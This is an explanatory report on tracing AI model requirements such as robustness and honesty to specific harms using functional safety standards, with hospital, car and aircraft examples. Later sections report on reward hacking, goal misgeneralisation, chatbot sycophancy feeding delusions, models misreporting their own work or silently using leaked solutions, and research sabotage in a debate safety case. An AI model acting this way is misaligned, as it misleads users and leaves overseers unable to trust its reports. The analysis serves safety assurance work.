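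Confirming the repair is just as difficult. Suppose the software company retrains the assistant on thousands of examples of patients with poor kidney function, and it now holds the incorrect doses it used to pass. It may also have started to hold correct doses of antibiotics for the same patients, delaying their treatment. A reviewer could read a new rule in a conventional program and see which orders it affects, but the company has to test the retrained assistant again on everything that matters.

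This weakens the second half of a safety integrity level, the amount of care it prescribes. Khlaaf notes that the rigorous techniques in the software standards assume that design and implementation determine what a program does. In 2023 she judged that static analysis (automated checking of code without running it), formal verification and comprehensive testing did not transfer to machine learning models, and that equivalents were missing or unfinished. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise finds a gap in showing that AI meets conventional good practice and calls for alternative safety arguments to fill it.

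The older techniques still protect the software around a model. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a calculation in a car's planning software produces an undefined value, which is passed on to the speed limit and causes uncontrolled acceleration. This is an ordinary systematic failure that a code review could catch.

Choosing an application helps much less with this definition than with those of the EUC, the intended use or the safe state. The hospital knows exactly what its assistant is for, but still can't work out from its design how the assistant will behave.

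### The levels and classes of TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by the AI's role and by how far engineers can assure the technology. It presents this scheme as an example. The hospital cases in the table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | The hospital relies on the assistant to hold unsuitable doses |
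| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system without making automated decisions | The model looks for faults in the dose-checking program and reports them to staff |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a safety-related system that can make automated decisions | The model proposes dose limits for a program that holds orders |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a safety-related system that makes no automated decisions | The model drafts warnings for a pharmacist to read |
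| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The assistant's mistakes send more unsuitable doses to the dose-checking program |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it | The model writes the staff newsletter on a separate computer |

Technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in Class III if no available methods can achieve that reduction. When TR 5469 came out in January 2024, before its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, nobody knew of an appropriate set of properties and methods for Class III at Levels A1 to C. At Level D, ordinary risk reduction is enough for any class because the AI can't affect the safety function. Level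 D is also the only level that allows a model to keep learning while in use.

Different parts of one system can fall into different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network can be in Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III. Ladkin objects to the assumption behind this division, that one part of an AI system holds the knowledge and fairly conventional software consults it. In NASA's experimental aircraft, the neural network was part of the controller, so its mistakes could directly affect the engines or control surfaces. The wording Ladkin quotes differs slightly from the published text, but the published text still makes the division. An AI agent that runs commands on a computer seems closer to the aircraft controller than to a store of knowledge that other software consults, although Ladkin doesn't make that comparison.

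TR 5469 doesn't assign a class to large language models. By inference, a general-purpose one taken on its own belongs in Class III. The methods for Class II start from a hazard analysis, and developers then have to answer four questions about their data:

- Does the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
- Does the test data cover the reasonable variations of each situation that causes a risk?
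- Is there enough test data, and is it diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable when an input varies in ways that people would regard as unimportant?

The answers TR 5469 suggests are for tests with a clear, correct result, which it calls test oracles. A general-purpose model has no single hazard analysis to supply the scenarios, and many of its tasks have no agreed correct answer. But the hospital assistant's hazards are known, and a pharmacist can judge whether it should have held a given dose. The same underlying model might therefore qualify for Class II in the hospital, if the company could show that its tests and other measures achieve the risk reduction. This fits the scheme's purpose, which is to classify AI for a specific application.

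Otherwise the hospital has an expensive choice. When reliable test oracles are hard to build, TR 5469 suggests a redesign that separates the risk from the AI and so moves it to Level C. That would not help a Class III model, because the missing methods are missing at Level C too. The hospital would need something close to Level D, where it assumes nothing about the assistant, including that it leaves correct orders alone. Suppose the hospital handles 50,000 orders a year. Any of them could then reach the dose-checking program with a dangerous dose. If the nurse misses one in ten and the hospital tolerates one release in ten years, the share p that the program may miss is given by

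50,000 × p × 0.1 ≤ 0.1, so p ≤ 0.00002

The conventional program is then allowed to miss only one unsuitable dose in 50,000, compared with one in 100 when only the doctors' 100 unsuitable doses a year reached it. Treating the model as a complete unknown is possible, but it makes the conventional program's target 500 times stricter.

### An operational design domain for each application

Khlaaf would restore the missing limits by giving each application its own operational design domain (ODD), as developers of self-driving cars do. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general-purpose model for every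 conceivable task.

For AI, Khlaaf divides the domain into five categories: the area of application, the people involved, the vector (the point at which a hazard enters or spreads, such as training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of the people affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations, record the hazards, and score each by likelihood and severity. They add mitigations and rescore the hazards until no undesirable risk is left.

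This gives the analyst an EUC, an intended use and a way to search for hazardous events, but it takes a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. A single area has 8 × 19 × 7 = 1,064 combinations, not counting the vectors. Most of these probably contain no hazardous event, but an assessor has to check them.

Estimating likelihood is the larger gap. Khlaaf calls it an open problem and leaves it outside the scope of her paper, so her method can rank hazards only once someone else supplies the probabilities. Without them, the hospital can't work out an integrity target.

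Somebody also has to keep the model inside its domain. A car can check some of its conditions with a rain sensor and a map. A language model often can't tell whether a question about insulin comes from a pharmacist or from a relative at home. Categories such as race and assets help an analyst think of hazards, but they don't supply conditions that software could check before the model answers. The hospital can enforce limits around its assistant, for instance by accepting orders only from its own prescribing software, but the developer of the base model can't do that for customers it doesn't know.

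### Components built on assumptions

Car suppliers have a related problem, because they often design a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, lets them develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier usually assumes certain hazards and conditions of use, derives safety requirements from them, tests the part against those requirements, and writes a safety manual for the carmaker. In its safety documentation (*Abbreviations and Definitions*), the chip maker Microchip says the company that builds the part into a system must verify and fulfil all the assumptions.

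The software company could treat the medication assistant in this way. It would assume that the hazard is a drug building up in a patient with poor kidney function, and that the assistant is required to pass no more than one in 100 unsuitable doses of that kind. An assumption of use, which the hospital could check, might be that every record contains a kidney test from the past two days. If the hospital tests some patients only once a month, the assumption fails for them, and the company's evidence no longer supports the claim.

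Even for ordinary parts, the assumptions can be hard to manage. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), a paper on car supply chains, noted an inherent ambiguity in the approach. McDermid and colleagues found the approach difficult to apply to a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor per wheel, one for each front wheel and another on the back axle, or motors only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements is more complex than analysing one actual design. But the motor turns a wheel in every arrangement, while a general-purpose model has no such constant task.

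McDermid and colleagues liken this kind of analysis to evals, the tests that AI developers run on a model's capabilities and behaviour apart from any one use. The likeness is only partial, because a safety element comes with assumptions that the buyer can confirm or reject, whereas a hospital given only a benchmark score has to guess which conditions the result depends on. The method therefore suits a product with a stated purpose, such as the assistant, much better than the model underneath it. If the model's developer then replaces that model with a new version, the company's evidence applies to a component that the assistant no longer uses.

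### Joining the developer's and the deployer's analyses

McDermid and colleagues propose linking the two kinds of analysis directly. Their modular safety case includes an argument about the general-purpose model, based on evidence from evals and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). This argument supports one about a model for one purpose, which supports one about the whole system, which in turn supports a wider ethical argument covering fairness and privacy as well as safety. The ethical argument allows the assessment to include discrimination without broadening the IEC definition of harm.

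The proposed link between developers and deployers is a list of "deviation classes", general ways in which models go wrong. One is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers wanted. In an example from TR 5469, a camera system is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows them around and may miss critical events elsewhere. A factory's analyst could combine the developer's general deviation with knowledge of the site to identify a specific hazard, such as the camera tracking someone down a corridor while another worker reaches into a press.

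McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. Engineers can talk about deviations in a conventional system because they can say fairly exactly what the system should do. A general-purpose model lacks that specification, so the factory has to decide what the camera should watch before it can look for "reward hacking" as a deviation.

A deployer's hazard analysis doesn't cover some of the dangers that worry AI developers. Google DeepMind, for example, sets thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to automate cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues argue that these capabilities are neither hazards nor failure modes, and compare them to "particular risks" such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts fuel, power and hydraulic lines at once. A hospital deploying a model would have no reason to include a biological attack in its operational design domain (ODD), so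 the developer or a national regulator has to analyse it.

Deployers also need information that only developers have. If the hospital buys a second AI product to check the assistant, and both use the same base model, one weakness may cause both to fail. Different models trained on the same data are also likely to share limitations. The hospital can't allow for this overlap unless its suppliers disclose it. McDermid and colleagues also consider the usual manual analysis unworkable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They suggest tools that inject simulated deviations, perhaps using general-purpose AI to search for new ones. An AI used this way could have the same blind spots as the models it examines.

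Dobbe doubts that repairs of this kind are enough and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Software has few physical limits, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or should not do, a problem Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Dobbe concludes that simpler, purpose-built models may be better in many safety-critical settings. But Dobbe accepts that unreliable AI can be part of a safe system. Airlines, for example, can use imperfect weather predictions because crews have real-time measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

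Dobbe rules out safety claims that start from the model. Safety goals have to come from the system in use, and engineers can then translate them into requirements on the model. The hospital could still require its assistant to report a missing kidney test, as long as it derived that requirement from the overdose it is trying to prevent.

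## Can robustness to distribution shift be traced to specific harms?

Engineers who build perception systems for cars already work back from an accident to requirements on a trained model, and many of those requirements concern distribution shift. For example, a model that learned to recognise pedestrians in sunshine may fail to recognise one in fog, and the car may hit that person.

### From a missed pedestrian to a set of images

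ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a software fault. If a car misses a pedestrian even though every part works as designed, the case falls under ISO 21448. That standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines its subject (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on how well the system performs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that an insufficiency can lead to hazardous behaviour under particular circumstances, which engineers call triggering conditions. Fog could be the triggering condition for a model trained only on data from sunny weather, so a distribution shift can be part of the causal path to a harm.

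According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers first specify and design the system, then search for insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, test it, argue that it is safe enough to release, and monitor it afterwards. They can automate some of the testing. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that turn triggering conditions, such as clutter or a narrow passage, into layouts for a simulator.

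ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this work to the AI model and its data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how developers can use it to derive requirements on a dataset from the safety requirements on the model. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification rather than a full standard, but ISO is replacing it with one, the ISO 8800 series, and registered the first part in October 2026. ISO plans general requirements for any AI technology, with later parts for particular methods such as machine learning.

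The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) specifies the evidence in more detail, with 34 items of documentation across six stages, from scoping to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) combines AMLAS with SOTIF for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the car brakes if a neural network classifies the object in the camera image as a pedestrian.

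The hazard analysis found that SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, with a high risk of death, although the driver might still brake in time. It also found that SMIRK could brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone, and the driver would have no chance to counteract that. Borg and colleagues traced these two hazards down to the images.

| Step | What the developers of SMIRK wrote |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
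| Operational design domain | A rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian |
| Performance requirements | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres |
| Robustness requirements | Recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance |
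| Data requirements | Images of every type of pedestrian in the domain, from every angle and at 10 to 100 metres, some of them partly hidden |
| Evidence | Tests on images that played no part in development, followed by simulated drives |

A matrix links the requirements on the model to those on the data, so a reviewer can see why the dataset has to include partly hidden pedestrians.

The network's training images showed three simulated adults and a cylinder. Engineers who had not helped develop it then tested it on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. On its own, the network produced false positives in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, twice the limit. SMIRK therefore has a monitor, a second network that compresses and rebuilds each image. SMIRK rejects images that the monitor rebuilds poorly, because a poor copy suggests that the image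 is unlike the training data. The monitor cut false positives to 0.015%, but it also rejected people, which raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

Nearly all of those people were the construction worker. SMIRK missed the worker in 2,600 images, up from 54, and the businesswoman in only 87, up from 74. If the three figures appear about equally often at close range, SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 8% of the worker's images within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, and its overall miss rate of 3.2% is well under the 7% limit. A separate limit for each type of pedestrian would probably have exposed a failure for the worker, whose job involves standing in the road.

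In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car. The network recognised them immediately, but the car still hit them at almost full speed.

The integrity target is the weakest part of this trace. Borg and colleagues took their limits from an AMLAS example and earlier research, and checked the main accuracy threshold in the simulator. Nobody derived the limits from a tolerable number of deaths. Work on an ISO technical report about such measures, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began only in June 2026.

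### A perception model with no safety rating

ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver can control it. Serious combinations get one of four automotive safety integrity levels. The mildest get the label "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary quality control is enough. Some developers take this label to mean that a component can't hurt anyone.

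*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A car is meant to offer hands-off driving only on motorways. On an ordinary road close to a motorway, its perception model wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The functional safety analysis rates this event QM because the situation is uncommon and the driver remains responsible. For the same severity and controllability, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

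Abbaspour and colleagues then express robustness as testable requirements. The model's accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the GPS position is off by up to 5 metres, when the camera image is noisy, or in light to moderate rain or fog. The model may also make at most one wrong classification in ten hours of driving. For the whole system, they suggest a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres.

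At 100 kilometres per hour, one error every ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the model could make 1,000 errors per million kilometres. The system would meet its target only if at most one in 1,000 of those errors led to an undesired event, and someone would have to show that. The thresholds are illustrative, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the original risk is too high. The example still shows that a model can contribute to a crash even when the functional safety analysis gives it no rating.

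### A runway system that gets worse at night

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try to trace robustness to specific harms in a more dangerous use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy. In their hypothetical system, three cameras feed three neural networks after touchdown. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight computer combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system gets aviation's strictest assurance level.

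The hazard assessment traces failures of the aircraft down to the network. The aircraft may steer wrongly if a network produces misleading estimates, which can happen when an image contains noise or distortion that the training images lacked. The aircraft may also lose steering altogether. A filter in front of each network discards images if the inputs have changed, for instance after a sensor update, and no estimates are produced if all three networks are blocked. The filter therefore guards against one catastrophic failure but can cause another. SMIRK's monitor has the same weakness, since rejecting an unfamiliar input is safe only if something else can take over the task.

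Two of the requirements address these failures. The training data must include every known, non-malicious variation that can affect the network's output in foreseeable conditions. The flight computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. But if the three networks were trained on the same images, nightfall might cause the same error in all three, and a check for disagreement would not catch it.

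Paul and colleagues build their safety argument on three claims: the requirements capture what people want from the system, the software meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions, and nothing else in the software has an unacceptable effect. Engineers can't always match parts of a neural network to requirements, so Paul and colleagues support the last claim by listing the network's possible failures and covering each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. They concede that it is hard to prove the list is complete.

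They also report tests of existing networks trained on simulated images of a single runway, each shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. The error in the table combines position and angle, and lower is better.

| Training images | Error in the afternoon | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 3.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained only on afternoon images was about 20 times worse at night. Training on all four conditions removed most of that gap, but the error at night was still four times the error in the afternoon. Night is also hard for the network trained only on night images, so the shift explains only part of the problem.

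These results support the causal path much better than they support a target. The error score combines metres and degrees, and Paul and colleagues do not use it to estimate how often an aircraft would leave the runway. They also leave open how to define an abnormal input, how to test whether a dataset is representative, and how to assign a failure probability to a network, as is done for a sensor.

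### What counts as a shift for a language model

SMIRK's developers could describe its domain in a few lines and check that their images covered it. A general-purpose language model is trained on an enormous collection of text and then on conversations, and usually only its developer knows what either contained. The hospital therefore can't tell whether an order given to its medication assistant differs from the model's training data, but it can find out which orders the software company used to test the assistant. Comparing new orders with the test orders is more useful for a safety argument, because the evidence covers only the conditions tested.

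Car makers will have the same problem if they connect a car to a general-purpose model in a data centre. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although ISO allows developers to use it as a reference where no other guidance exists.

A shift that is hard to notice can still greatly reduce performance. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models the same tasks, with the instructions either all at once or in pieces from a simulated user over several messages. Across six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, average performance was 39% lower when the instructions were spread over several messages. The models did almost as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instructions, so the rewording needed to split the instructions explains little of the drop.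 Newer models may cope better, but a developer who tested only single messages would not have found the problem.

Safeguards can weaken in a similar way. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its models' safety training may degrade over long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This gives a crisis helpline most of what it needs to trace robustness to a specific harm. The harm is a caller's death, and the triggering condition is a long conversation, which software can detect by counting messages. The helpline could test its safeguards in increasingly long conversations and pass callers to a person before they reach the longest length tested.

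Shifts in meaning are harder to detect. SMIRK's developers first gave their monitor the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting large changes, such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the monitor could not detect a cone or a cube because the background outweighed the difference. They had to crop the image to the area around the object. A monitor for text could miss small changes in the same way. An order that reads "per dose" instead of "per day" differs by one word from thousands of familiar orders, but that word can triple the amount a patient receives. An order full of spelling mistakes may differ much more from familiar orders and still be safe.

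A bounded domain for the assistant therefore has to limit the contents of an order rather than its wording. The hospital can list the drugs, units and patient ages that the company has tested. Ordinary software can check those fields, but it can't check the notes doctors type in the same way. If the assistant ignored the notes, its input would be bounded, but it might miss an allergy recorded only there.

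### Goal misgeneralisation

In all these cases the shift makes a model worse at its task. A model can also stay competent in new conditions but pursue a different aim from the one its designers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It can happen when the two aims lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so training does not reinforce one more than the other.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an AI agent to play a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but in the training levels, reaching the coin always meant reaching the end.

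Input monitoring can easily miss this kind of failure because the coin, walls and obstacles all look familiar and only their arrangement has changed. A monitor strict enough to reject the new arrangement would probably reject many harmless new levels too.

Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose the software company rewards the assistant when its verdict matches the reviewing pharmacist's, and all the pharmacists in the training records were careful. The assistant could learn to recognise unsuitable doses or to predict what the pharmacist on duty will accept, and both would earn the same reward. Suppose it learns to predict the pharmacist, and the hospital then hires one who approves almost everything. With access to this pharmacist's recent decisions, the assistant could predict another approval and pass an unsuitable dose. This could happen even if the drug, the dose and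 the patient all resemble cases from the company's tests.

An analyst who suspects this can require that the verdict on an order not change when only the pharmacist changes. The company can test that by submitting the same orders with different pharmacists on duty. But the requirement covers only the mistaken aim the analyst thought of. An analyst can find fog or darkness by studying the road, but many different aims may fit the same training data, and nobody can tell directly which one the model has learned. A separate check after the assistant, like the one Paul and colleagues want after their networks, is more dependable here because it works regardless of why the verdict is wrong.

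### A new dosing unit

A single, named shift is much easier to trace to a specific harm. Suppose the hospital's prescribing software has always stated children's doses of an antibiotic as a daily total, which nurses divide into three. A new version states the size of each dose instead. A doctor used to the old version enters 15 milligrams per kilogram as the daily total, but the order now gives the child that amount three times a day. A 20-kilogram child would receive 900 milligrams a day instead of 300.

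The separate dose-checking program lets the order through because each 300-milligram dose is below a fixed maximum that allows for adult doses. The company tested the assistant only on daily totals. The assistant treats 15 as an ordinary number for this drug, so it passes the order.

Say that doctors make this slip 20 times a year. If the nurse still misses one wrong order in ten and the hospital still tolerates one release in ten years, the limit on the share p that the assistant may pass is

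20 × p × 0.1 ≤ 0.1, so p ≤ 0.05

But the change of unit affects the nurse as well as the model, because the nurse is also used to seeing 15. If it leads the nurse to miss half of the wrong orders, the limit falls to 0.1 / (20 × 0.5) = 0.01. The hospital should use this stricter figure unless it has also tested how well nurses catch wrong orders on the new form.

| Link | For the new unit |
|---|---|
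| A named harm | A child's kidneys suffer damage from three times the intended dose |
| A causal path to it | The unit changes, the doctor enters the old figure, the assistant passes it, and the nurse releases the order |
| A checkable requirement | The assistant converts each order to a daily total and holds it if the total exceeds the limit for the child's weight |
| An integrity target | The assistant passes at most one in 100 of these wrong orders |
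| Evidence | Tests on orders in the new unit, both correct ones and ones with planted errors, then a log of held and released orders |

This trace is complete. Catching all of about 300 planted errors would support the target at 95% confidence, provided the errors resemble those doctors make. The correct orders are needed too, because an assistant that held every order would also catch every planted error.

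The evidence applies to one drug and one change of unit, so the next change needs its own trace. The hospital can reduce that work by having the prescribing software hold any order in a unit that the company has not tested for that drug. This rule does not depend on the model, and it covers units that nobody has thought of yet. Like SMIRK's monitor, it will also stop inputs that the model would have handled correctly.

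## Can honesty be traced to specific harms?

An engineer can trace robustness from a condition in the world, such as fog or a new dosing unit, but can't do the same for honesty, because a false statement usually does harm only if somebody relies on it. That person could be a user who acts on a wrong answer, a user whose delusion a chatbot keeps confirming, or a developer who accepts a model's false account of its own work. The hazardous event and the evidence that it happens differ in each case.

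### Acting on a wrong answer

The shortest path to an injury is for someone to ask a chatbot about a medicine, get a wrong answer and take a poisonous dose. The poisoning is the harm, and taking the dose is the hazardous event.

The most prominent recent claims of this kind come from lawsuits. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards.

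The states have not yet proved any of this. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they are also suing under consumer protection laws. A court might therefore decide whether OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety without working out how any one answer led to an injury.

Even proof that the chatbot's advice poisoned the patient would not show that the chatbot was dishonest. If the advice was an honest mistake, making the chatbot more honest would not have helped the patient. The relevant measure for this path to harm is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have given none.

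Common scores can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge without letting models look anything up. Its score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and a question the model declines counts as zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.57. A model could get that score with 75% right and 18% wrong, or with 60% right and 3% wrong, but it would misinform six times as many people in the first case. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the same test for factual recall but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

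### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that a model makes contrary to its own belief, intending someone to accept it as true, and inaccuracy as a false belief. The paper treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pushing it to say something else.

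The test puts the model under pressure, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for a client who would prefer a falsehood. It then asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, sometimes with extra questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another model identifies what each answer asserts, and ordinary code compares the results. The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, and it is inaccurate if its neutral answers contradict the facts.

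In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). None of the leading models they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

Scores have risen a lot since then, and the best on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is 96.28 out of 100. But the score counts every response that is not a lie, including evasive responses and those where the model has no stable belief. According to Scale Labs, these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model with the top score could be plainly honest on only about two-thirds of the questions.

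Newer models are not always more honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's figures from April 2026, gives Claude Mythos Preview an honesty rate of 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 90.3%. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview, although its factual score was about the same as its predecessor's. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt (the instructions a deployer gives the model) called for it. In its written reasoning, it recognised the claim as false but judged it "low-harm".

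That judgement was probably right, but it makes the score hard to use in a hazard analysis, because MASK counts a requested hoax about the moon the same as a false statement about a patient's medicines. MASK also does not count misleading omissions as lies. It leaves out matters of opinion, so a high score gives little reassurance about flattery, which mostly consists of opinions.

### Agreement that feeds a delusion

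Sycophancy is a chatbot's bias towards pleasing users by agreeing with them. It may worsen a mental illness or lead to an injury when someone acts on a delusion.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives the most direct look at such conversations. It found that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. But the study looked at conversations that had already gone wrong, so its percentages do not show how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour.

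Other evidence comes from users' own accounts. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a user describes a friend who already had mental health problems and gradually became psychotic after using ChatGPT for several months. About 2.56% of the discussion in that study concerned delusions linked to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports milder harms, including worse health anxiety and bad home maintenance advice given because the chatbot didn't challenge a request. These accounts make it plausible that sycophancy can lead to harm, but they don't show how ill the friend would have become without the chatbot.

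The hazardous event is hard to identify because the damage builds up over months. An analyst could define it as the chatbot endorsing a user's dangerous plan, such as stopping a prescribed antipsychotic. A tester can count such endorsements. The matching requirement would be that the chatbot must not endorse stopping a prescribed medicine without a doctor's advice. This is much narrower than "the model shall not be sycophantic", and it would not prevent the months of flattery that came before the endorsement.

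Anthropic measures the broader behaviour in about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, in which another model scores dozens of traits, including encouragement of user delusion. Mythos 5.1 scored as less sycophantic overall than earlier models. But Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often difficult to interpret and mainly useful for comparing models, so an analyst can't convert them into endorsements per year.

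### True statements that do harm

A chatbot can feed a delusion without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models a user talking with a sycophantic chatbot. In one version, the chatbot can present only true information, but its training still rewards it for winning the user's approval.

A chatbot can mislead a user just by selecting which true facts to mention. In an invented example, a user thinks there is a 10% chance that their colleagues are plotting against them. Ten true facts are relevant. Five each double the odds of a plot and five each halve them, so all ten together leave the chance at 10%. The chatbot mentions only the five that support the suspicion. If the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, and the user thinks a plot is 78% likely.

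This chatbot would pass a test for false statements, but it is still dishonest under the definition used here, which rules out misleading omissions. Other harms can occur even when a model is completely honest. The states allege, for example, that ChatGPT helped people plan attacks. A full and accurate answer to someone planning a shooting is more dangerous than a false one. The developer needs the model to refuse, which it can do without lying. A hazard analyst who included honesty in this case would have to list it among the causes of the harm.

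### False reports to the people in charge

Engineers, like users, rely on what a model reports. If engineers accept a false report as safety evidence, every claim that depends on it may fail.

The pressure vessel from earlier shows how this leads to an injury. Its relief function may fail on at most 0.002 of demands. A standard approximation for a part that can fail unnoticed between tests is

PFD ≈ λT / 2

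where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. With 0.004 such failures a year and a test every year, the result is 0.002, which just meets the target. Now suppose an AI maintenance assistant reports a test every year but runs one only every five years. The true figure is 0.004 × 5 / 2 = 0.01, so the vessel overpressures five times as often as its owner can tolerate, and the records look perfect. The harm is still an explosion, and the hazardous event is still overpressure. The false report is a cause that defeats the evidence for the barrier.

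Anthropic has measured related behaviour in its own models, and the rates vary widely with the situation. In 0.18% of training episodes, a classifier that flags only clear-cut cases found that Mythos 5.1's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. The rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks was 0.59%. In a separate test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task somewhere in the files, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes another measure from an earlier Anthropic document, in which 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of its code were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

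Anthropic does not report that any of these cases injured anyone. But if a model copies an answer without saying so, its developer could misjudge what it can do. The two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of nearly 400, so a single "honesty rate" would probably be useless as an integrity target. A target needs to specify which false report it covers and who relies on that report.

### A safety case built on debate

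*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to connect honesty to a specific harm. It outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage that research, for example by faking data or putting false claims in a paper. In this scenario, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

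People may be unable to judge such work directly if the agent is more capable than they are, so the company trains it through debates between two AI systems. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other assigns each claim a probability. A model that imitates human judges settles the smallest claims, and the outcome determines the rewards. The rules are supposed to make answering honestly the winning strategy.

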